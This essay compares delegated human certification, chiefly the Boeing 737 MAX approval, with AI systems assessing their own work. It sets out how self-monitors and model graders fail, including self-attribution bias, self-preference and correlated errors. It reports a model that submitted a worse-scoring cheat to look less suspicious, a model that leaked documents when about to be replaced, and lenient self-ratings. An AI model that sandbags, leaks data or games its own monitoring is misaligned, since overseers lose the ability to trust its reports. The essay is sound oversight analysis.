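# How AI systems that assess themselves differ from people who certify their own work

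## What makes a person's certificate of their own work worth anything

In self-certification, a person or firm formally declares that its own work meets a standard, and others rely on the declaration. An electrician does this when she signs off wiring she installed, and an aircraft manufacturer does it when its engineers sign, on the government's behalf, that its new airplane meets the safety rules. Institutions accept such signatures partly because inspectors are scarce and partly because whoever did the work often knows it best.

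People now rely on something similar from AI systems. An AI self-assessment is a system's report on its own outputs, conduct or dispositions, such as that the program it has written works or that it would not deceive its user. A certificate is any claim of soundness that others rely on, whether a person or an AI makes it. The human practice is an obvious precedent for trusting an AI's self-assessment, but whether it is a good one depends on why a person's certificate deserves trust, and much of the reason lies outside the person who signs it.

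Most of these AI systems are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed once people start using the model. A developer can run many copies, called instances, from one set of weights at the same time. Each instance has its own conversation and task, so the instance that writes a program and the one that reviews it may have identical weights. Between reading a prompt and producing a word, an instance does many calculations in sequence, and the intermediate numbers are its internal activity. Anyone who holds the weights can record that activity, while nobody has comparable access to a human engineer.

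### A certificate as evidence

A certificate is useful to the person relying on it to the extent that it changes the chance that the work is faulty. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change:

P(faulty | pass) = P(faulty) × P(pass | faulty) ÷ [P(faulty) × P(pass | faulty) + P(sound) × P(pass | sound)]

This is the share of passing items that are faulty. Suppose 10% of items are faulty and the certifier passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 items, 900 are sound and 855 of those pass. How much a pass is worth then depends on how many of the 100 faulty items also pass.

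| Share of faulty items passed | Faulty items passed | Sound items passed | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| 80% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The worth of a certificate depends almost entirely on the false-pass rate, the share of faulty items that the certifier passes. Suppose 10% of items are faulty and the certifier passes 95% of the sound ones. If a fifth of the faulty items also pass, the chance that a certified item is faulty falls to about 2.3%. If four fifths pass, it falls only to about 8.6%, and at 95% the certificate is worthless because faulty and sound items pass equally often. Passing every sound item, instead of 95%, would lower the 2.3% only to 2.2%.

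That number is hard for outsiders to see. The strict certifier in the example approves 87.5% of all items and the lax one 93.5%, so a customer who sees a stream of approvals could easily mistake one for the other. A good record helps less than it seems to. If only 1% of items were faulty to begin with, 0.2% of the items passed by the strict certifier would be faulty, compared with 0.8% for the lax one. Both would look excellent for years, mostly because the work was good.

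### Delegated certification in aviation

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner design before the airplane can carry passengers. Because its staff is limited, the FAA has let qualified people in industry do part of the checking for more than fifty years. Under the current program, Organization Designation Authorization, which dates from 2005, the FAA authorizes a company to appoint some of its own employees to a unit that acts for the agency. During the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. The manufacturer shows that a system meets the rules, a representative confirms this on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA reviews the representative's work, in principle focusing on the riskiest parts, before certifying the design.

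The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the airplanes later crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots. It did so repeatedly until they could no longer recover.

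Several bodies then investigated the approval. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its language is often accusatory, but on delegation it agrees in substance with two less partisan reviews. The first is the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The second, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the people certifying for the FAA were adequately independent.

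None of this is a case against self-certification itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them expertise they lack, and that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged. The US safety record was also very good, with one passenger fatality on US airlines between 2010 and 2018. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought that this record had bred overconfidence in the system. That is at least plausible, because a clean record can reveal little about a certifier when most of the work is sound.

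### What keeps the false-pass rate down

Faulty work gets certified when the certifier misses the fault, or knows of it and signs anyway. Human institutions have remedies for both, but in the case of the 737 MAX, those remedies formally existed and had mostly stopped working.

Against missed faults, the familiar remedy is to have other people look, preferably people whose training and assumptions lead them to miss different things. Add a second certifier to the example who also passes 95% of sound items and 20% of faulty ones, and whose mistakes are unrelated, and the 2.3% falls to about 0.5%. (If the two have the same blind spots, it does not fall at all.)

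The FAA should have provided the second look at Boeing's work on the 737 MAX. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before approval, it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 representatives worked at Boeing, and the FAA office that oversaw them had 42 or 45 staff, depending on the count, of whom about two dozen were engineers. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the MCAS safety documents but later delegated those as well. As a result, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

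More outside reviewers would not necessarily have been enough. One FAA office knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS in 2016 to act more forcefully, because its test pilots took part in the flight tests, but it failed to tell the other offices. FAA managers also overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor on other safety questions, including one about a lightning-protection feature on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, though only a quarter of the staff surveyed responded. A reviewer from another institution has different blind spots but may feel some of the same pressures.

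A certifier who is tempted to sign for faulty work also has to consider that colleagues may know about the fault and report it. On this point the MAX record is more troubling than if nobody had noticed a problem. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed that concern, found "No real requirement violation", and made minor adjustments. Several representatives also knew that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation in a simulator, while federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. The pilot judged the condition catastrophic. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representatives reported any of this to the FAA.

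So people with the right knowledge raised more or less the right questions, and raised them with their employer. This was partly because the new program put Boeing managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, to keep the agency from getting too many inquiries. Fear probably played a part too. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The two senior managers of the MAX program whom committee staff interviewed knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

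Some people did speak up. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to the program's general manager in June 2018 that production pressure was endangering safety. He got a meeting five weeks later, but Boeing kept raising production. Colleagues who speak up help only if someone with the power to act hears them and is willing to act.

Much of the silence broke no rule, including the representatives' failure to pass on the ten-second result, which shows how narrow a certificate can be. The inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that, as aircraft systems grow more complex, meeting every applicable regulation does not necessarily make an airplane safe. In the terms of the worked example, "faulty" could mean either breaching the written standard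 or being dangerous. A certifier may have a low false-pass rate for breaches and a high one for danger, which is what passengers care about.

A certificate is also worth more when the signer could lose something by certifying wrongly. Before 2005 the FAA appointed individual engineers to certify on its behalf, and those engineers dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. One engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. Boeing now appoints, pays and supervises the representatives. They still have a personal stake, but some of it now gives them a reason to sign, because refusing may displease the people who decide their pay and promotion, while the FAA very rarely removes anyone. In one case more than three years passed between the agency's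 first concerns about an engineer and its decision not to renew the appointment.

A single engineer's recollection of the old system is limited evidence, but union representatives of the FAA's own staff made the general point before the crashes. In February 2017 they objected that expecting a company with large financial incentives always to make the right findings "contradicts human nature".

Finally, a regulator can check a sample of the certified work and punish false certificates, which gives even a dishonest signer a reason to be careful. How well this works depends on what the checks look for and how severe the penalty is. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA's findings against delegated companies often concerned minor matters such as paperwork errors. In 2020 the FAA proposed a penalty of about $1.07 million, alleging among other things that Boeing managers had put undue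 pressure on members of the certifying unit between September 2018 and May 2019. If so, the pressure continued for two months after the second crash. Five years later the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3.1 million for a longer list of violations. Among them, a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the airplane did not meet the standards. The FAA did not say whether the member signed. The episode can be read as a success, since the certifier reached the right finding under pressure, but it is also evidence that the earlier penalty had not ended the pressure.

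Withdrawing the privilege of self-certification may hurt a company more than a fine. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for individual airplanes of that model, the last step before delivery. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. That year it also renewed Boeing's general authorization for only three years instead of the standard five, to force improvements, according to a senator's letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

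The FAA came close to measuring the false-pass rate before it gave Boeing the privilege back. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the certificates for some of the airplanes in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable production quality findings over eight months whoever had issued them, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes. This is better evidence than a clean record because it compares two certifiers on similar work. But the agency published no rates, Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs, and the comparison would not reveal faults that both certifiers miss. It also concerned finished airplanes, whereas the trouble with MCAS lay in the approval of a design. The inspector general apparently thinks there is more to examine, and in November 2026 opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers, according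 to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

### Where human certifiers resist inspection and repair

All of these supports work from the outside, and for people there is little alternative, because nobody can read a certifier's mind to see whether "this is sound" matches what the certifier believes. To learn what Boeing's representatives had known, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gathered an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held two dozen official interviews, which it could do only after the crashes. Some questions about intention stayed open even then. In March 2016 Boeing's program managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, and within hours the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the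 two steps.

Asking the person is an imperfect substitute because people lie, and because they may explain a decision with a sensible reason that had little to do with it and believe that explanation.

Human character is also hard to change. A company that doubts an engineer's candor can train, warn, reassign or dismiss them, but it has no dependable way to make an evasive person frank, let alone to do so for 1,500 people and check that it worked. The committee's proposals reflect this limit. It wanted better training, quicker removal, and a clear channel for representatives to take their worries straight to the FAA, and only the training is even partly an attempt to change the people. A developer, by contrast, can record a model's internal activity and alter its weights, which is the main reason to think that an AI's word might in some respects come to be worth more than a person's.

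### Human and artificial insiders

Martin and Mercer (2025) make a similar comparison in *I'm Sorry Dave*, starting from personnel security, the discipline of protecting organizations from the people they trust. They define a human insider as a person who abuses an organization's trust in ways that could do harm, and observe that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". They had first sketched the idea in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI. In the longer paper they describe human and AI insiders by the same characteristics: how deliberate the harmful conduct is, how far an outsider directs it, how well it is hidden, whether the propensity arose before or after the organization extended its trust, and how much access the insider has.

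Their subject includes theft and sabotage, which go beyond certificates, but excludes an engineer who certifies a bad design in good faith, because that engineer betrays nobody. They use the same method, though, of taking the safeguards that work for people and asking which of them have an equivalent for AI systems.

Martin and Mercer argue that a fair number of the safeguards used for people carry over to AI systems. Organizations vet people before trusting them, and could likewise test a model's honesty and competence before giving it access, using the developer's published description of the model as a sort of CV. They monitor staff afterwards, and could monitor AI systems too. Colleagues notice when someone behaves oddly, and models could similarly check one another's outputs, with different vendors used to try to avoid shared blind spots. Martin and Mercer argue by analogy, without experiments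 to show that these safeguards work for AI, and they call the evidence on insider risk flimsy for both humans and AI.

Safeguards that depend on an insider having something to lose apply less well to AI systems. An AI system has no debts or criminal record for a vetting officer to examine. Deterrence for employees means making a would-be insider feel likely to get caught, but the paper's version for AI is aimed at outsiders who might plant or manipulate a system. The paper also says that people can face legal penalties, at least in theory, while it is unclear whether anyone could hold an AI accountable in a meaningful sense, and there is no agreement on who should answer for its actions in the meantime.

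## Who the "self" is when an AI assesses itself

One person signs an airworthiness certificate, and anyone who doubts it knows whom to ask. "Claude assessed its own work" is less definite. The American company Anthropic gives the name Claude to all its language models, and the assessor might be the running copy that did the work and still has access to the conversation, a new copy that has never seen the work, or an older model with the same name. Sometimes the assessor is really Anthropic, with some help from Claude. How closely the assessment resembles a person certifying their own work depends a good deal on which of these did the assessing.

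### Five assessors

| Who assesses | Nearest human counterpart | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same instance, in the same conversation | An author rereading her draft before she hands it in | She can put the draft away for a week, while the instance still has in front of it whatever misled it |
| A fresh instance of the same model | The same author after she has forgotten writing the draft | People cannot forget on request, or review a draft as a hundred copies at once |
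| An earlier or later model of the family | A colleague whom the same firm trained | One model may have supplied the other's training examples |
| Another developer's model | An inspector from a rival firm | The model has no job or good name of its own to protect, and may have learned from much of the same text |
| The developer | A manufacturer that certifies its own product | The product can write part of the certificate, and the manufacturer can retrain it |

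A fresh instance of the same model is the hardest case to classify as self or other. An engineer who returns to her design after a year brings her skills and the gaps in them, but she also remembers the arguments she won over it and would be embarrassed if it turned out to be wrong. A model's weights hold the skills and gaps but none of the history, so an instance reviewing a program has no access to the conversation in which another instance wrote it unless somebody pastes it in. The reviewer may therefore share the author's blind spots without having a past decision to defend. In people, the blind spots and the urge to defend past decisions usually come together, so a manager who wants to avoid either has to find another reviewer.

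"The same model" can refer to more than one version, because developers save many versions during training and may keep a variant without the usual refusals for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's abilities and test results, mostly describes the finished model but gives some results for earlier versions. An employee who passed an honesty test last month is still the same employee, but a model may change enough during a month of training that the test needs repeating.

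### Rating a conversation from inside it

Anthropic uses the narrowest form of self-assessment daily. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Claude instance that has just answered a user then receives a short instruction, roughly to reflect on the safety of the conversation. It replies with a brief rating that covers whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason. The user never sees this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). When the user writes again, the instance therefore has no record of the rating it just gave, whereas a human reviewer would remember it.

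Self-assessment is attractive partly because it takes little extra computing. The system still holds its intermediate calculations from reading the conversation, so it only has to process a short instruction and produce a few more words. A separate safety model has to reread the conversation along with a long set of rules, which 凤凰网 reports can take up nearly a quarter of a system's computing. Self-assessment adds less than 2%.

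Zhang and colleagues set the method to wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations. At that setting, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, so its false-pass rates were 22% and 6%. The stronger classifier was also a language model, which sorted conversations using written instructions.

The 1% false-positive rate matters more than it seems to because most conversations are harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand is harmful. Out of 100,000 conversations, self-assessment would flag 78 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in fourteen would be right. That is accurate enough to help decide which conversations people should read, but far too unreliable to justify acting on a single flag.

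Both percentages also measure agreement with another model rather than correctness. A Claude model, Mythos Preview, set the standard in training too. It was more capable than the models being trained, and it worked through the safety rules and wrote the example ratings that those models learned from. In a second stage, the models earned marks on six criteria, including naming the right category of harm, correctly reporting whether they had refused, and giving a priority close to Mythos Preview's. So the instance rates its own conversation, but it uses a standard of harm it learned from another Claude model.

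The models seem to have learned more than a list of violations. When Anthropic left every example of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, the models still caught those kinds of misuse almost as often. Detection also depends heavily on a model's ability. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at a 1% false positive rate.

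The rating mostly assesses the user, though. Claude is like a shop assistant who notes after each sale whether the customer seemed to be paying with a stolen card, which is not certifying her own work. Only one item in the rating, whether Claude refused, concerns Claude's conduct, and anyone can check it by reading the reply. The method's successes have been discoveries about customers. It traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and in September 2026 it led the company to a group that was using Claude to write scripts for large-scale romance scams. The method is therefore a weaker precedent for trusting an AI's word about itself than its name suggests.

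Claude is judging its own conduct when it has complied with a harmful request, because flagging the request then amounts to conceding that the answer was a mistake. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, worries about these conversations in particular. Small moderation models understand less, but the user has not tried to persuade them with the prompt that got the main model to cooperate. The instance that rates its own conversation still has that prompt in its context. O'Shei would keep both kinds of check, which seems sensible, but argues from how the systems are designed and offers no measurements.

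Anthropic's figures are only indirect evidence on whether an AI instance goes easy on an answer because it wrote that answer. When the company tried self-assessment as a live filter, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who can see what triggers a block rephrases until something gets through. Anthropic therefore runs the ratings in the background, groups the flags by organization every night, and passes accounts with several urgent flags to its safety staff. This addresses attackers who learn from the filter, but not an instance's possible leniency toward its own answers.

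### The same patch in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether a model tends to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own. They call this tendency self-attribution bias. A conversation with a language model consists of user turns and "assistant" turns, which are the model's. The researchers placed the same action in either a user turn or an assistant turn.

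In the researchers' baseline, a user opens a new conversation by presenting an item such as a patch (a proposed change to a program) and asking for a rating out of ten. In the previous-turn version, the patch appears in the assistant's previous turn, and the user then asks for the rating. In the same-turn version, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply. The researchers also varied whether the patch came from the model rating it or from another source. They report testing ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though their list names eleven.

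The main tasks were these:

- **Correct code.** Models fixed real software problems from a public benchmark, limited to problems that a weaker model had failed to solve. Running the project's tests showed whether each patch worked.
- **Insecure code.** The researchers planted comments in the source files, as if from the project's maintainers, that encouraged unsafe practices such as letting outside input run as a command. They kept only the patches that followed the bad advice, then asked for a risk rating or a decision on approval.
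- **Computer use.** In 200 written scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, an assistant took some action and the model rated its risk. Here the researchers supplied the actions.
- **Leaked documents.** In a simulated company, an assistant that was about to be replaced could forward confidential files to outsiders, and the model rated what it had done.

They measured the first task by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the rater gives a randomly chosen working patch a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect rater scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

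When the model rated its patches in a fresh conversation, the AUROC was 0.99, meaning it ranked a failing patch above a working one about 1% of the time. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated a patch in the same reply that contained it, and to 0.92 when it rated the patch one turn later, so the error rate rose to about 11% and 8%. Ratings of failing patches went up a good deal, and ratings of working ones much less. This is worse than general leniency, which a reader could correct by subtracting a point from every rating.

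In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve insecure patches from inside the conversation as from outside. Each of those approvals was a false pass. In the earlier worked example, a fivefold rise in the false-pass rate, say from 10% to 50%, would raise the chance of a fault after a pass from 1.2% to 5.5%. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

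Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models identical insecure patches in fresh conversations and varied only whether the patch was attributed to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Average ratings mostly stayed within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. The patch's position in the conversation mattered far more, especially when the model really had written it. When GPT-5's patches were presented to Claude Sonnet 4 as its own earlier output, Sonnet's AUROC stayed at 0.99.

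In the baseline, the same model looked at its own patches in a fresh conversation and almost always told the good from the bad. That fits badly with the idea that a model misrates a patch simply because it still misunderstands the problem. Khullar and colleagues think that models recognize their own answers, but leave the mechanism open. The computer-use scenarios complicate this explanation a little, since ratings shifted there too, even though the researchers had supplied the actions. Giving the models more room to reason before they answered did not reliably help.

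People have a similar weakness. Psychologists have found that people put more money and effort into a failing course of action when they started it themselves, and that they come to see the option they chose as better than the ones they rejected. Khullar and colleagues draw on this research, but the remedy differs for a model. An engineer stays attached to her design after she leaves work, presumably in part because she knows it is hers. But labeling a patch as the model's own barely changes the model's rating, and copying the patch into a new conversation removes most of the bias. Copying takes little computing, and an employer can't do the same for an employee. On this one point, a fresh instance of the model may judge its work better than a human author judges hers.

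That seems to conflict with Anthropic's design, which asks the same instance to assess itself in the same conversation. Seven months before the announcement, Khullar and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, warned that follow-up questions tempt developers because they are simple and save computing, but probably make monitoring worse. The conflict is smaller than it seems because Anthropic trained its models for this job and mostly asks them about the user. Still, self-attribution bias would make an instance miss harmful requests more often when it granted them than when it refused. The 78% figure combines all conversations, so it can't show whether this happens.

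Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, most of them produced by other models or people. The bias often disappears on these examples, so the monitor looks better in testing than it will be in use, and developers may set the alarm threshold in the wrong place.

The experiments used short, simple tasks, unlike the hours of work that current systems do, and developers have since replaced all of the models with stronger ones. A baseline of 0.99 suggests that the failing patches were fairly easy to spot, and harder ones might show a larger or smaller effect. The researchers also left out cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action, which left no rating to compare. This may have removed some of the models that were hardest on themselves. These limits give little reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which appeared in every model they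 studied, though not in every task.

### Models that grade their relatives

Self-attribution bias concerns one piece of work in two positions. Self-preference, a related and older finding, is the tendency of language models to favor their own writing when they judge several texts. In 2024 Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 can recognize its own writing, and they linked that ability to the preference. Wataoka and colleagues offered another explanation the same year, that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, which includes their own. In 2025 Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the preference extends to other models of the same family. This matters here because developers usually choose another of their own models as the assessor.

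A model's preference for its own answers can be justified. Khullar and colleagues point out that a stronger model may pick its own answers because they are better. They also cite Chen and colleagues, who used questions with checkable answers and found that most of the harm from self-preference occurs where the model is wrong.

For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic tested whether its models judge an AI agent more leniently when told that the agent is Claude. Several models scored how safely an agent had behaved in synthetic transcripts, some of which included unacceptable acts such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The instructions said that the agent was either Claude or another developer's model. In fact, a small Claude model that was not among the graders had produced every transcript, so no grader was scoring its own work.

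Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 4.5 measurably favored transcripts presented as Claude's, especially when the instructions reminded the model that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored them by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was under 0.1 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released between some of these models, still showed noticeable favoritism in three of the four test variants.

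That is reassuring about the effect of labels, which Khullar and colleagues also found to be small. But a grader could ignore the word "Claude" and still be lenient toward work whose reasoning resembles its own, and this test could not detect that leniency. A more informative test would use transcripts that the grader, or a closely related model, had produced, along with an independent way of knowing which acts were bad.

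Anthropic relies on such grading for important results. It used a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals to measure how well Mythos Preview follows its "constitution", the company's statement of how its models should behave. The grader scored about 1,000 transcripts per model on 15 dimensions. Mythos Preview beat every earlier model tested on eight of them, including overall spirit, and tied with the next best on the rest. Anthropic acknowledged that a model that reasons about situations as its grader does may earn favorable scores for that reason alone. It still thought bias was a minor factor, citing an earlier self-preference test.

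The models under test included Opus 4.6, so the grader was also marking a near copy of itself, yet it gave higher marks to its successor, Mythos Preview. This counts in the grader's favor, because simply favoring itself would have produced the opposite result. But the result doesn't rule out a shared preference for a certain way of behaving, which Mythos Preview might have had in a purer form.

Human readers can make up for some of this, depending on which transcripts they read. Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search 1,000 transcripts of Mythos Preview for signs of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts with suspicious scores and judged one to be a real case, in which Mythos Preview had found several ways to cheat on a task and submitted a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. So a weaker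 model can catch a stronger one from the same family. But a person who reads only what the grader flagged can find its false alarms but not its misses. Larger searches could have the same problem, including the one for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude reviewed millions of transcripts from Claude models.

### Claude's review of Anthropic's verdict

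In published self-assessments, the assessor is usually the developer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives the company's view of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. One of its corrections shows that a developer's certification can be wrong even when no model contributed to the error. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping people build biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs.

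About 50,000 people had access, and Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, had not considered these platforms, an oversight of the kind human assessors also make. Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low", up from the "very low" it published. To find out whether anyone had exploited the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message the contractors had sent, and staff read the transcripts that remained unexplained. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

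The August report also contains Claude's review of the section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. The reviewer was an instance of Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes.

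The review began by stating its conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It called the section candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms, as The Next Web reported:

- Part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. (A model that has trained on a test may pass it without having the quality that the test is for.)
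- Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published an abstracted version.

The review also disclosed that senior people had argued for and against the decision to raise the assessed misalignment risk from very low to low. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it published the report without doing so.

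An employee who checks the company's report on how its employees behave is in roughly this position. The questions that Boeing's representatives raised about MCAS stayed inside the company, whereas Anthropic printed the objections, though they somewhat weakened its own case. All three objections called for more disclosure or less reassurance. They also addressed something that ordinary readers have to take on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi was moderately encouraged by the report, presuming that the company was not silently omitting the worst. A reviewer with access to the internal record can help check that presumption.

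It is harder to say how far to trust Mythos 5's review, because readers would trust the model as a reviewer largely because Anthropic found that it behaves well. Anthropic had rated its conduct in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. If that finding is sound, the review adds useful detail. If it is wrong in the way that matters most, and the model would hide things when it had reason to, one would still expect it to write about the same review, with a candid opening and three moderate criticisms. The review is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's staff did not carelessly leave things out, but weak evidence that the model itself is honest. Anthropic also chose the reviewer, the question and the material, much as Boeing appointed its own representatives.

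METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, provided an outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) covered the same section as Claude, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Claude, the company's own model, had therefore seen far more of the record than METR had. The FAA was in a similar position with MCAS. A reviewer who has only the report can test whether its argument is consistent, but will struggle to notice what its writers left out. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the METR review but did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some of its method in response to the company's comments.

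METR had more information when it reviewed the separate section on automated R&D, the risk that AI systems speed up research, including AI research, beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had already concluded that the February report's section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. For the August report, Anthropic shared a private version and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR was free to disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

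In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Claude's review and METR's covered different sections, so comparing them doesn't show which reviewer was stricter. Claude mainly questioned whether Anthropic's account was complete, while METR, with comparable access, questioned one of the company's conclusions.

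## Whether copies of an AI make the same mistakes

Reviewing a patch in a fresh conversation removes most of a model's leniency toward its own work, but the new instance has the same weights as the one that wrote the patch, and so the same blind spots. If a model wrongly believes that a method of storing passwords is safe, the instance that writes the login page and the instance that reviews it will probably both accept that method.

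Two assessors have correlated errors when they go wrong on the same cases more often than independent assessors would. This is different from bias, which is a lean in one direction, such as scoring everything a point too high. Two unbiased assessors can still miss the same faults. Correlated errors are also different from dishonesty. An honest assessor will pass faulty work if it can't see the fault, and asking it to be more honest won't help.

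### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose two reviewers check the same work, which contains 1,000 faults, and each misses 10% of them. The first misses 100. If the second's mistakes are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 10 faults get past both. If it instead misses 80% of what the first missed, 80 get past both. The second reviewer misses 100 faults overall in either case, so testing each reviewer separately wouldn't show whether the second catches many of the faults the first misses.

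For larger panels, statisticians use the correlation between two reviewers' errors, written ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they always coincide. (In the example of the 80 shared misses it is about 0.78.) Suppose n reviewers score an item, the errors of each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they spread, and every pair correlates at ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ². Averaging divides the sum by n and therefore divides its variance by n²:

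variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ² × [1 + (n−1)ρ] ÷ n

The average of m independent reviewers would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers, the number of independent reviewers that the group is worth:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n−1)ρ]

With 30 reviewers and ρ = 0.2, the effective number of reviewers is 30 ÷ 6.8, or about 4.4. With ρ = 0.906, it is 30 ÷ 27.3, or about 1.1. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.2 a million reviewers would be equivalent to no more than five independent ones.

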